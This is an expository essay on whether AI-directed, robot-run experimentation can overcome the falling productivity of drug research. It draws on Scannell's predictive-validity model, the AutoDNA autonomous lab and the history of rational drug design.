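# Does AI-directed experimentation escape the failures of brute-force screening?

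## The experimental loop and the two explanations of past failure

In AI-directed experimentation, software decides which laboratory experiment to run next and interprets the results, usually with robots handling the samples. Researchers use it to look for drugs, materials and better ways of making biological molecules, and many of them expect it to make science much faster. Drug research is a good place to test that expectation because it has already had one huge increase in experimental capacity. From the 1980s onward, laboratories screened far more molecules and read far more DNA for each dollar they spent, but the number of new drugs per dollar did not go up. AI may be the remedy if scientists chose those experiments badly, but if the experiments measured the wrong things, choosing them better will mostly speed up the search for the wrong things.

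### One turn of the loop

In the early 1970s the pharmacologist James Black and his colleagues were looking for a drug to reduce stomach acid. They wanted to block the H2 receptor, a site on stomach cells where the body's histamine binds and triggers acid secretion. Jack Scannell, who studies why drug research has become so expensive, describes the project in the interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. He knows one of the chemists who worked with Black.

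The chemists chose a compound, made it, gave it to an animal and measured how much acid the stomach produced. Someone then had to interpret the result, because a compound that barely lowered acid might bind weakly to the receptor, or it might bind well but leave the bloodstream too soon. The answer changed the team's working picture of which chemical structures do what, which guided the choice of the next compound. Drug chemists call this cycle a design-make-test loop. It contains four jobs that different people or machines can do: selection (choosing the experiment), execution (running it), interpretation (working out what the result means) and model building (updating the picture, whether in a chemist's head or in a statistical program). In a closed loop, software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and each result informs the next choice.

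An assay is a laboratory test that gives a candidate a score, in this case the acid measurement. The target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug is supposed to act on, in this case the H2 receptor. The animals' acid output was a proxy, a quantity that researchers measure because the outcome they care about (here, relief for a patient) is too slow, costly or dangerous to measure for every compound. A proxy's usefulness depends on its predictive validity, which is the correlation, across candidates, between the proxy's score and the outcome of interest. According to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a model has high predictive validity if it ranks candidates in the same order that testing them all in patients would.

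Black's project had very low throughput, meaning it could test few candidates per unit of time or money. Scannell remembers hearing that each turn of the loop was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds. He also calls each turn "remarkably informative", because one experiment on a living animal showed how potent a compound was, how it moved through the body and what side effects it had.

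### More experiments, fewer drugs per dollar

Screening robots needed a simpler test than a living animal, and a change in the meaning of "target" made one possible. In the 1960s, pharmacologists inferred that a receptor existed from how different tissues responded to different compounds. Scannell recalls that Black's assay for the first beta blockers used a piece of beating guinea-pig heart. By the 1980s and 1990s, the industry thought of a target as a single protein, the product of a single gene. A purified protein can sit in a small plastic well, and a robot can add a different compound to each of thousands of wells. Drug companies built robotic workcells to do this, which is how automation first entered biomedical research at scale, according to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review of the field. Combinatorial chemistry, which makes large families of compounds by joining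 building blocks in many arrangements, provided compounds to test, and cheap DNA sequencing revealed new proteins to target.

This was blind screening, in which the laboratory tests a fixed collection and no result changes what it tests next. Chemists then improved the "hits" in an ordinary design-make-test loop, where results did guide the next test. In the early years they improved potency first. Other faults showed up only in more realistic tests, when, according to Scannell, it was too late to fix them.

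Raminderpal Singh and Scannell write in Drug Target Review that DNA sequencing has become ten billion times more efficient, and X-ray crystallography (a way of finding the shape of a protein) ten thousand times. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold, halving about every nine years. Scannell and his co-authors named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips.

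Since about 2010 the fall has stopped. Scannell's OECD chapter describes a modest uptick, and in the interview with Lubroth he says that the figure has "bumped around flat" and has not started to climb. Approval counts look healthier because they leave out spending, whose growth caused the fall. Approvals never collapsed, running at 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, and the FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, against an average of 38 a year since 2007. But half of the 2025 drugs had a rare-disease designation, so each of those has fewer patients to help.

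The decline began around 1950, decades before anyone had a screening robot, so the robots are not to blame for it. The puzzle is why such large gains in experimental capacity failed to stop it. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, see only two explanations: powerful headwinds cancelled the gains, or many of the gains were illusory (or both). There were headwinds. A new drug has to beat a growing stock of good, cheap generics, regulators have become more careful since the 1960s, and companies with high profits habitually added money and staff. Mass screening may therefore have worked quite well while something else hid the benefit. But drugs now fail in clinical development more often than they did in the 1970s, as the same paper points out, and this fits badly with that explanation. Overstaffing does not make a drug fail in patients, though a shift towards harder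 diseases could. Scannell thinks that generics caused such a shift by removing the reward for working on diseases that researchers already knew how to treat.

### Blind selection or poor proxies

One explanation for the disappointing gains is that selection was blind. Chemists could make a practically infinite number of compounds, so any fixed library is a tiny and fairly arbitrary sample. Blind screening also uses each result only to keep or discard one compound, not to improve the choice of the next. On this view, the robots worked well and the only problem was how they were directed, so a machine that chooses experiments and interprets the results will get much more out of them.

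People who build such machines usually present this as a promise rather than as history, and they have some results to support it. Eve, a "robot scientist" that its makers reported in 2015, used statistics and machine learning to prioritise compounds instead of testing every one, as a conventional screen would, and it identified an anticancer compound with potential activity against malaria. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review, lists a project that tuned the conditions of an enzyme assay after trying only 7% of the possible combinations, although a competent scientist would not have tried them all either.

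OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a larger experiment, reported in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Over two months and more than 36,000 tests, their AI-driven system cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40% against an earlier benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Jewett says "the integration of artificial intelligence and autonomous labs is one way" to get medicines to patients sooner. He may be right, but 36,000 tests is also a lot of brute force. Having the same robots run the same number of tests, chosen by a simpler rule, would help show how much the AI's choices contributed. Companies such as Lila Sciences are still betting on AI-run laboratories, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, makes AI-directed experiments central to his forecast for biology.

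The rival explanation is that the proxies were poor. Around 90% of drug projects that reach human trials fail there, and as Scannell remarks, nearly all of them had presumably worked well in mice and cell lines. Singh and Scannell call bad laboratory models "false positive-generating devices". Very few molecules would make a useful drug, so an assay that wrongly passes even a small share of the useless ones will fill the shortlist with them. Running the assay faster produces false positives faster, each with an expensive human trial ahead of it. Scannell told Lubroth that feeding AI with data from poor biological models "simply increases the number of wrong ...". A learning algorithm trained on the assay's results will learn to predict which molecules pass the assay, whether or not they would work in patients.

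This account also offers an explanation for why drug discovery got worse over time. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked in people. Those drugs became cheap generics, so demand for new ones disappeared, which left less use for the models. The diseases that still need drugs, such as Alzheimer's and advanced solid cancers, have weak models. Scannell adds that small differences in predictive validity matter more than most people in the industry think, enough for a slightly better model to outweigh a hundredfold gain in throughput. He has an interest in this argument because he has advised companies that sell better models and now runs a biotech company whose pitch depends on the quality of its animal evidence. His figures should therefore be checked, though his interest is no reason to think the argument is wrong.

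The two explanations predict different results in patients. If blind selection caused the past failures, an AI-run laboratory using today's assays should produce candidates that survive human trials more often. If poor proxies were the cause, the same laboratory should find high-scoring molecules sooner, but they should still fail in people at about the usual rate. There should be exceptions where the assay measures something close to the desired outcome, as with a rare disease that has a single genetic cause or an industrial process whose yield can be measured directly. Both explanations predict faster and cheaper work before trials begin, so speed in the laboratory is not evidence for either one.

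History does not clearly separate the two explanations, because Black's chemists had both informed selection and a good proxy, while a screening robot with a purified protein had neither, at least in the first round. Both explanations could also be partly true. They are harder to tell apart if AI chooses the assay as well as the compound, because choosing a better assay is one way to repair a poor proxy. Scannell does not object to that. He criticizes firms that pick whichever biological model is easiest to automate, and says the best arrangement is "quality plus quantity".

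### What AutoDNA automates

Execution was the first part of experimentation to be automated, and the automation is still improving. One of the most complete examples is AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University for experiments on DNA and RNA. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) described it in a preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, and *Nature* published a later version on 4 November 2026. 江 (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, that earlier autonomous laboratories usually had experts configure the instruments and set the procedure, and added AI to single steps such as literature search or data analysis. AutoDNA takes a request in ordinary language and divides the whole job among six agents, which are programs that run on large language models.

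In the preprint's version, a planning agent drafts a procedure with help from an agent that searches the literature, and an agent that keeps the reagent inventory rules out what the laboratory cannot supply. A programming agent turns the plan into instrument code, using short descriptions of what each machine can do, such as "set temperature" for a thermal cycler. An execution agent schedules the code, runs it and checks the results. If the results are poor, a hypothesis agent suggests a cause and the planner revises the procedure. Some of this shows real laboratory skill. In a routine test for a genetic sequence, the programming agent closed the tube lids before heating, although the plan had not mentioned lids. It also noticed that it had left out a transfer step, without which the instruments would have measured empty wells.

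The most demanding demonstration of the agents' ability to choose what to try was a problem in DNA synthesis, where an enzyme adds one chemical letter at a time to a growing strand. The agents compared two washing buffers and kept the better one. They then guessed that the enzyme reaction was inefficient, added a surfactant, and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other ingredients. The yield dropped when they tried to shorten the reaction, and they stopped. Gel analysis of an eight-letter test strand gave an average yield of 97.7% per step, comparable to but no better than a published result that human experts had reached by hand.

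The time savings, by contrast, came from scheduling. In the first round of that search, the planner proposed two similar procedures, and the execution agent merged them so that the pipettes could serve both at once. Scheduling of this kind cut the exploration from 1,434.7 minutes to 398.7, a factor of 3.6, but did not improve the choice of experiments. The DNA storage demonstration is also mostly a feat of execution. The system wrote digital data into 78 DNA strands and read it back, using 25 instruments and 9,365 hardware steps over 162.9 hours. According to 江, the version in *Nature* needed 11,382 operations.

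AutoDNA's planning and hypothesis agents also handle selection and interpretation, but on a small scale. Model building is harder to find. Wu and colleagues describe no statistical model of the chemistry that the system refits after each round. Instead, the system carries a stored procedure from one job to the next.

The experiments also still involved people. The preprint reports no manual intervention in the storage run beyond topping up reagents. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, lists more human work based on the *Nature* paper: people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

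Interpretation can go wrong even when execution is very fast. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, now iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. The lab's best-known paper, from 2023, claimed that it had made dozens of new materials within days. The journal later corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims.

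AutoDNA's task was easier in one respect. The goal was to make DNA, so the yield of DNA measured the outcome of interest directly. Turner notes that the demonstrations involved no cells or animals, so the laboratory has not yet been tested on a case in which a good score does not mean a good result.

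## How search effort and measurement quality trade off

In AutoDNA's experiments the score was the outcome, so a higher score always meant a better result. A drug laboratory's scores only partly predict what happens in patients. The laboratory can spend its money on testing more candidates or on a more predictive test, and Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to quantify this trade-off.

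### Candidates, scores and thresholds

Each candidate in the model has a true value, R, and a proxy score, Y. R is how well the candidate would do in the final test, which for a drug is regulatory approval. The proxy can be anything people use to decide which candidates to take forward, such as a binding measurement from a robot screen, a result in mice or an experienced chemist's gut feeling. Both R and Y follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The correlation between them, ρ (rho), is the proxy's predictive validity. If ρ is 1, the proxy ranks the candidates perfectly, and if ρ is 0, its ranking is no better than chance.

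The laboratory takes a candidate forward if Y is above some threshold. A candidate is truly good if R is above another threshold, which Scannell and Bosley set high because so few molecules would make useful drugs. The threshold on Y also represents throughput, because faster robots let a laboratory test more candidates and so set a higher threshold. A laboratory that requires a score 2.32 standard deviations above average has to test about a hundred candidates to find one, and at 3.09 standard deviations it has to test about a thousand.

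Scannell and Bosley measure the quality of the decisions by the share of selected candidates that are truly good:

share truly good = P(Y above its threshold and R above its threshold) ÷ P(Y above its threshold)

Statisticians call this the positive predictive value. It suits drug research because each stage costs more per candidate than the last, so most of the money goes to following up the selected candidates, good or bad.

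### What 0.1 of validity buys

When good candidates are rare, raising ρ by 0.1 usually improves this share more than testing ten times as many candidates does. This holds over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, and in parts of it the extra 0.1 outweighs a hundredfold increase. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) works out a case in which one candidate in a thousand is truly good and the laboratory takes forward the top one in ten thousand. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the share of its selections that are good, from 5% to 10%. To reach 10% with ρ still at 0.4, the laboratory would have to test about 40 times as many candidates. These percentages follow from the normal distribution.

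A simpler calculation, which neither paper contains but which uses the same assumptions, shows why the exchange rate is so steep. Each candidate's true value has a part that the proxy captures and a part that it misses:

R = ρY + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

Here ε is another standard normal number, unrelated to Y. Suppose the laboratory tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score. It has selected on Y alone, so the part that the proxy misses is on average no better than in a candidate picked at random. This leaves

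expected true value of the winner = ρ × expected maximum of N standard normal numbers

The expected maximum grows very slowly with N, from 3.85 for ten thousand candidates to 4.86 for a million. A laboratory that tests a million candidates with a ρ of 0.4 can therefore expect its winner to be 0.4 × 4.86 = 1.94 standard deviations above the average candidate. With a ρ of 0.5, it can expect practically the same result from only ten thousand candidates (0.5 × 3.85 = 1.93). Raising ρ by 0.1 has the same effect here as testing a hundred times as many candidates, so the better proxy would still break even if each test cost a hundred times as much.

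The same formula gives the expected true value of the winner for other combinations:

| Candidates tested | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 3.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 1.94 | 2.43 | 3.89 |

Going from a hundred candidates to a million adds only 0.24 to the value of the winner when ρ is 0.1, but 1.88 when ρ is 0.8. Scannell and Bosley, who measured the share of good selections, also found that throughput adds almost nothing when validity is very low and a great deal when it is high. They conclude that a company should get a good proxy first and then speed it up, as long as the faster version is about as valid.

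The hundredfold figure depends on how good the measurement already is. With ten thousand candidates, improving it from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth only about eight times as much testing, while improving it from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth roughly ten billion times as much. The figure also depends on what the laboratory wants. With the same number of candidates, going from 0.4 to 0.5 is worth 100 times as much testing if the goal is to raise the average value of the winner, but only about 40 times as much if the goal is to raise the share of selections that clear a high bar. The second number is smaller because a weaker proxy leaves more of a candidate's value to chance, which sometimes lifts a candidate over the bar even when the average is no higher.

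Laboratories need throughput as well as validity, because they can't get the full benefit of an excellent proxy if they take forward a large share of their candidates. *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (Mellnik and Scannell, 2025) extends the model to treat success as a matter of degree, and gives the example of a trial that 39% of candidates pass. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the chance that a passing candidate would be profitable by 18%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increased that chance by only 1.5%. Only about 2% of all candidates in this example are good enough to be profitable, so when 39% pass, no more than about 6% of those can be good enough, even with perfect ranking.

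Scannell and colleagues also estimated the effect in money, using the costs of a typical large company's pipeline and treating all the work before human trials as a single proxy. Raising that proxy's ρ by 0.1 changed the value of the research nearly as much as doubling the profit from every drug that reached the market. Yet textbooks class every correlation from 0.5 to 0.7 as "medium".

Their best historical example comes from antibiotics. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested dyes, probably no more than several hundred, on bacterial cultures and infected mice. One dye protected the mice but did nothing to bacteria in a dish, because the body has to convert it into its active form. A screen on purified protein would probably have missed it. Refining that dye led to Prontosil, the first sulfa drug. More than six decades later, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 robotic screens of up to 500,000 compounds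 each, mostly looking for molecules that blocked a single bacterial protein. The screens produced five leads and no broad-spectrum drug worth taking into trials. A compound that blocks an isolated protein may never get into a living bacterium, or the bacterium may pump it out.

Scannell and colleagues calculate that the best of 200 compounds at a correlation (ρ) of 0.8 is more likely to work in people than the best of ten million at 0.2. But nobody measured either correlation. GlaxoSmithKline also had a harder goal than Domagk, because it wanted a drug that would kill many kinds of bacteria. Scannell and colleagues reply that the industry found plenty of such drugs between the 1940s and the 1960s with methods Domagk would have recognised. Their reply is fair, but the case only illustrates the model and does not test it.

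### Several weak tests in a row

Drug projects put candidates through a series of tests, and several mediocre proxies can partly make up for the lack of a good one, but the laboratory has to screen many more candidates. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, one candidate in ten is truly good, and each test passes only candidates whose scores would put them in the top tenth of the original pool. With a perfect test, the laboratory would screen ten candidates for each good one it found. With one test at a ρ of 0.9, it screens 14. Two tests at 0.7 require 33 and three at 0.6 require 70, because each added test also rejects some of the good candidates. Both combinations also produce a worse shortlist than the single test at 0.9. With four tests at 0.3, the laboratory screens about 739 candidates for each good one, and slightly more than half of its shortlist is still bad.

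In that example, each test correlates with the others as strongly as it does with the true value. A second test is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. By the standard formula for the correlation of a sum, averaging two proxies that each have a ρ of 0.4 gives a combined ρ of about 0.53 if their errors are independent, but only 0.41 if the scores correlate with each other at 0.9. Scannell and Bosley found that a second test can even worsen the selections if it correlates strongly with the first but only weakly with the outcome.

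Scannell told Lubroth that he helped found his current company, Etheros, because its compounds had protected nerve cells in 12 blinded animal studies. The studies covered macaques, rats, mice and pigs, with conditions ranging from crushed spinal cords to normal ageing. He jokingly calls the advantage of such varied models "uncorrelated wrongness", since each should have its own reasons for failing to predict what happens in people. The principle is good, but the models may also share some reasons for failing, because none of them is human.

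### Where AI enters the model

Scannell and Bosley's model has no feedback loop, so it describes blind screening. Working out what AI adds means deciding which quantity in the model each kind of AI changes. Neither they nor the 2022 review does this in full, so the mapping below is an inference from their model, not one of their findings.

Better experiment selection on the same proxy acts like a larger N. Suppose a laboratory uses active learning, in which a statistical model chooses each experiment and is updated after the result, and finds the top scorer among a million candidates after testing only ten thousand. Its acceleration factor (the number of tests blind screening would have needed, divided by the number it used) is 100. With a ρ of 0.4, the expected true value of its winner rises from 1.54 to 1.94. That gain is as large as the gain from raising ρ to 0.5 and continuing to screen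 blindly. Better selection on the same proxy can't add more within that pool, because the laboratory has already found the top scorer. Searching a pool 100 times as large would add about 0.34.

This makes it harder to blame the past failures on blind selection. If AI selection works like a larger N, it multiplies the same quantity that the screening robots multiplied. Its defenders can reply that the robots tested too few candidates. A computer can search collections of imaginary molecules that no laboratory could make, and under the formula a search that large can make up for a lower ρ. The best of a trillion candidates at a ρ of 0.4 has an expected value of 2.84, slightly more than the best of ten thousand at 0.7.

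But the computer has to predict the assay scores, and its predictions are a further proxy. Mellnik and Scannell therefore count an AI model that predicts binding as a decision tool with its own predictive validity. If the predictions correlate with the assay at 0.7 and the assay correlates with the true value at 0.4, the predictions correlate with the true value at only 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, assuming the prediction errors are unrelated to the true value. The best of the trillion is then worth 1.99, which is hardly better than testing a million real compounds, although the laboratory still saves a great deal of money if it skips those million tests.

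AI can also raise ρ in some quite ordinary ways. In 2016 Scannell and Bosley left random measurement error out of ρ, because a laboratory can reduce it by repeating the test. The 2022 review includes it, because a manager has to decide on the results as they come. It also notes that repeat runs of some assays correlate at less than 0.7. Suppose repeat runs of an assay correlate at 0.64 and its ρ would be 0.5 without noise. The noise lowers its actual ρ to 0.4 (0.5 times the square root of 0.64). Robots that handled every sample identically, or software that spotted failed runs, could recover some of the lost 0.1. If they recovered all of it, more careful execution would help as much as a hundredfold increase in testing.

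More precise measurement stops helping once the remaining error comes from the difference between the assay and a patient, which careful pipetting cannot remove. Shaywitz (2026) writes in *AI in Drug R&D* that perfectly reproducible data from a weak proxy mostly let researchers "characterize the wrong thing with greater precision". To get past that limit, AI would have to help scientists choose or build a better assay, or combine assays with different faults.

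AI may also improve the starting pool by proposing candidates that are more likely to be good. In Scannell and Bosley's equations, each test multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. If those rates stay the same, doubling the ratio at the start doubles it at the end, whatever the value of ρ. Human genetics may already improve the pool in this way. Scannell and colleagues report that projects with human genetic evidence for their target are roughly twice as likely to succeed. They treat the evidence as a source of higher predictive validity, but one could equally treat it as a filter on the pool, as long as the benefit is counted only once.

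The AI's proposals have to work better in patients, but they may only score better in the assay. Shaywitz points out that databases list more than a million bioactive ligands (molecules that bind to a biological target), while only thousands of drugs have reached the market. A program that learns from ligands will presumably fill the pool with more ligands. Improving the pool in the model's sense requires information about which ligands work in people, and there is far less of that.

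Most AI work seems to have gone into searching faster. Shaywitz, who co-wrote the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026) with Scannell and others, led by Andreas Bender, reports that the team modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and probability of success across drug development. Improving success in human trials helped most, especially around Phase II, the mid-stage trials where many drugs turn out not to work. Yet much AI research concentrates on finding ligands, because data are plentiful there. The review isn't independent support for Scannell's view, since he was on the team, but the explanation is plausible.

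### How much depends on the assumptions

The normal distribution is probably the easiest assumption to relax. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and report results that were often similar and sometimes "predictably different". The tails matter most because the rare candidates are there. If a few candidates are enormously better than the rest and the assay makes only ordinary errors, the highest scores will mostly belong to those few, and mass testing will be worthwhile even with a modest ρ. If instead the errors have the long tail, for example because some compounds interfere with the chemistry that produces the reading, the highest scores will mostly be mistakes, and testing more compounds will produce false positives with even higher scores.

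A single fixed ρ is harder to defend, because a proxy can be good for one disease and poor for a closely related one. Cancer researchers long tested drugs on fast-growing cell lines, and found drugs that worked well against childhood leukaemias and a few other fast-growing cancers but had limited use against most slower ones. A correlation averaged over all cancers would have hidden both the successes and the failures. Scannell and colleagues call the conditions under which a proxy predicts well its "domains of validity". ρ can also fall as a search selects more strongly for high scores. The trillion-compound calculation is therefore the least trustworthy one above, because it relies on a correlation measured among ordinary candidates still holding among the most extreme ones.

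The most serious problem is that ρ is hard to measure. To measure it properly, a company would have to give patients a representative sample of candidates, including those the proxy rejected, which it cannot do. The candidates that reach people all scored well, which distorts any correlation calculated from them. Under the model's assumptions, a proxy with a ρ of 0.5 across all candidates would show a correlation of only about 0.18 among the top 1% of scorers. A weak match between animal results and trial results is therefore weaker evidence against the animal test than it seems.

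Comparing proxies also requires large samples. By the usual formula for comparing two correlations, telling a ρ of 0.4 from one of 0.5 takes about a thousand candidates for each proxy, and Scannell and Bosley estimate that there are only around a thousand approved drug molecules in total. So hardly anyone could detect this difference, even though it is worth as much as a hundredfold increase in testing.

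The high failure rate in human trials is not enough to infer ρ either. In the 2022 example, which assumes that one candidate in a thousand is good, nine out of ten selected candidates fail whether the laboratory screens ten thousand at a ρ of 0.5 or 400,000 at 0.4. The model shows that a small fall in average validity could have cancelled the enormous gains in throughput since 1950, but not that validity fell. Scannell and Bosley present their account of the decline as a hypothesis.

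Researchers can sometimes estimate ρ by using an assay to test drugs whose effects in people are already known. This works best for diseases where many drugs have already been through human trials, but Scannell and Bosley note that companies have less reason to pay for the testing by then.

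## Rational drug design in the 1980s as an earlier bet on intelligent selection

Many drug chemists chose their compounds with great care while the number of drugs per dollar was falling, and in the 1980s several large companies paid for a systematic attempt to replace trial and error with design. This attempt, which they called rational drug design, relied mainly on structure-based design, in which chemists study the three-dimensional shape of a protein and build a molecule to fit it. Blaming the decline on blind selection therefore means overlooking a serious attempt at the alternative. If the industry mainly lacked intelligent selection, rational drug design should have left some mark on the results in patients.

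### Choosing well without a structure

James Black's slow experiments on stomach acid led to Tagamet, an ulcer drug that by 1980 had passed Valium as the world's best-selling medicine, according to Pharm Exec. Scannell told Lubroth that measuring several properties in each experiment kept Black's chemists out of "local optima", meaning compounds that beat all similar compounds on one measure but will never become drugs. He added that pharmacologists of that period inferred receptors from tissue responses, so almost by definition a chemical could act on a receptor and produce an effect they could see.

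The blood-pressure drug captopril is a cleaner test of selection because the same laboratory tried both random testing and design on the same target. David Cushman and Miguel Ondetti, at the drug company Squibb, wanted to block ACE, an enzyme in the hormone system that raises blood pressure. In *History of the Design of Captopril and Related Inhibitors* (1991), they recall testing about 2,000 fairly diverse chemicals, starting in 1970, without finding a specific inhibitor. In March 1974 they discussed a paper about a compound that strongly blocked a different enzyme, carboxypeptidase A. Nobody had seen the structure of ACE, but they guessed that, like carboxypeptidase A, it had a zinc ion at its active site, and that it cut two amino acids off a protein chain rather than one. They therefore designed a similar inhibitor that was one amino acid longer.

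Their first compound was about 30,000 times weaker than captopril, but it blocked ACE specifically, which none of the 2,000 had done. Adding a methyl group made it about 15 times stronger. Replacing the zinc-binding part with a sulphur-containing group made it another 2,000 times stronger and produced captopril. The work took a year and a half and required about 60 compounds and two assistants.

Before they designed captopril, however, Cushman and Ondetti had spent six years studying peptides (short chains of amino acids) from the venom of a Brazilian viper, and had learned from them which sequences ACE binds best. One of the peptides, teprotide, had already lowered blood pressure in patients. Squibb dropped it because it was expensive and did not work by mouth, but it showed that ACE mattered at a time when most researchers thought the whole hormone system unimportant for blood pressure.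 Cushman and Ondetti also had a good assay, which tested compounds on a piece of guinea-pig gut. Success in this assay was "highly predictive" of lower blood pressure in living animals. So captopril combined clever selection with a proven target and a good proxy.

Chemists also had statistical models that predicted a compound's activity from its chemical properties. Green (2025), in *AI in drug design*, traces this practice back to the nineteenth century and notes that the specialists who built such models were early users of neural networks and active learning. *What has computer-aided molecular design ever done for drug discovery?* (2006), a review of marketed drugs that computers had helped to design, opens with the example of norfloxacin, an antibiotic launched in 1984.

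### Building a molecule to fit a protein

With a protein structure, chemists could see what Cushman and Ondetti had to guess. To get one, a laboratory makes the protein, purifies it and grows it into crystals. A crystallographer then passes X-rays through a crystal, records how they scatter and works out where the atoms are. In the early days this could take most of a career. Blundell (2017), who worked in Dorothy Hodgkin's group, recalls in *Protein crystallography and drug discovery* that Max Perutz worked on haemoglobin for 22 years before he saw its shape, and that Hodgkin needed 35 years for insulin.

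Next, the designers look for the binding site, usually a cleft where the protein holds its natural partner. On a computer screen, they try molecules in the cleft, looking for shapes that fill it and chemical groups that attract the atoms lining it. Chemists make the most promising molecule, and someone measures how strongly it binds to the protein or blocks it. The crystallographer then solves the structure again with the molecule in place. The new structure may show what a poor score alone does not, such as an empty pocket or a group pointing the wrong way, so it helps chemists interpret results as well as select molecules. They then change the molecule and repeat the process. Chrencik, Su and colleagues (2026) call this cycle designing, making, testing and analysing in *The evolving role of structural biology in pharma*, an account of this work at the drug company Merck.

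In 1976, in one of the first attempts to design new molecules this way, researchers designed compounds to fit a site on haemoglobin and make it release more oxygen. When no one had crystallised the target, designers could model it on a related protein. In the early 1980s they modelled renin, which acts one step before ACE in the same hormone system, on fungal enzymes. Crystallographers had the structures of those enzymes partly because companies had studied them for use in cheesemaking.

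### What people expected

In 1981 Fortune ran a cover article titled "Next Industrial Revolution: Designing Drugs by Computer at Merck", which *An Updated Review on Developing Small Molecule Kinase Inhibitors* treats as the formal arrival of computer-aided design in drug research. The enthusiasm lasted all decade. *Rational drug design, medicinal chemistry, planned serendipity and the impact of automation* (O'Connor, 1993) quotes a SmithKline Beecham vice-president who in 1990 called rational design "the key to the future" and thought the traditional methods nearly exhausted. A year later Forbes suggested that rational design might take half of the research money at large drug companies by 2000. Eli Lilly bought a Cray-2 supercomputer that was expected to speed up its research, according to COMPUTE!'s *Supercomputer Medicine* (1990).

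O'Connor lists the new companies Vertex, Agouron and Arris as wholly or largely devoted to rational drug design, and BioCryst, founded in Alabama in 1986, had the same idea. The Harvard Crimson's *Start Ups at Cutting Edge of Science* compared Vertex's plan to a locksmith building a key from scratch. If chemists know the exact shape of an enzyme, they can design a small molecule that blocks it.

The industry's trade association had spent years telling the public that companies must make or screen 10,000 compounds to find one drug. O'Connor, who worked at Bristol-Myers Squibb, thought that some people in the industry had come to believe their own publicity and that, with costs rising fast, managers found it hard to resist a method that promised to skip most of the 10,000. Some chemists were not persuaded. *With enough understanding and computing power, it should be possible*, published in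 Chemistry World, describes a room at the writer's first employer labelled CADD, for computer-assisted drug discovery. The older chemists across the hall had put up a sign reading BADD, for "Brain-Assisted Drug Discovery".

Companies spent less on rational drug design than the headlines implied. O'Connor estimated that it made up 5 to 10% of drug discovery budgets in 1991, based on information from colleagues at other firms and sales of the necessary computers. He called the estimate hit-and-miss, but even if the true figure was twice as high, most discovery work still used other methods.

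### What the designed drugs did

Merck's dorzolamide, an eye drop for glaucoma that the FDA approved in 1994, was the early success of rational drug design. Chrencik and colleagues credit it with showing, for the first time on an industrial scale, that protein structures could guide drug chemists. The target was a safe choice because doctors already prescribed pills that lowered eye pressure by blocking the same enzyme, carbonic anhydrase. *Recent advances in pharmacotherapy of glaucoma* lists the pills' side effects, which include tingling fingers, fatigue, kidney stones and serious blood disorders. The enzyme's structure helped Merck's chemists improve an old family of compounds so that patients could put the drug directly into the eye. It didn't add to their understanding of glaucoma, which was already enough to choose the target.

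The drugs against HIV protease are more impressive. HIV uses this enzyme to mature into an infectious particle. Crystallographers published its structure in 1989, and by 1997 four companies had each developed a successful drug that blocks it: saquinavir, ritonavir, indinavir and nelfinavir. *Emerging Promise of Computational Techniques in Anti-Cancer Research* calls nelfinavir, from Agouron, the first drug that US regulators approved entirely as a result of its target's structure. "Entirely" seems too strong, because Blundell explains that HIV protease resembles renin, so chemists had reason to expect that compounds like their renin inhibitors would block it too. There was also evidence for the target before any protease blocker had helped a patient with HIV, because virologists had found that disabling the enzyme by mutation made the virus noninfectious.

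The influenza drug zanamivir probably owes more to its target's structure than any of these drugs do. It blocks neuraminidase, an enzyme that new viruses use to break free of the cell. Chemists already had a weak inhibitor, and the crystal structure showed an unused pocket beside it. Filling that pocket with a positively charged group made the inhibitor thousands of times stronger. *Antiviral drug discovery and development* says that this design "heralded a new era" in antiviral drugs. No earlier neuraminidase blocker had worked in patients, so the designers did take a risk on the target. The risk was smaller than for most human diseases, though, because the virus plainly causes the illness and researchers can grow it in a dish. The gut absorbs zanamivir poorly, so patients have to inhale it.

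Absorption caused far more trouble for renin inhibitors. Captopril had shown that blocking this hormone system lowers blood pressure, so the target was sound. Merck, Pfizer, Glaxo, Wellcome and many other companies worked on structure-guided renin inhibitors between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, and chemists made molecules that bound very tightly. But the molecules resembled pieces of protein, which the gut tends to break down or fail to absorb. The first renin inhibitor to reach the market, aliskiren, arrived only in 2007.

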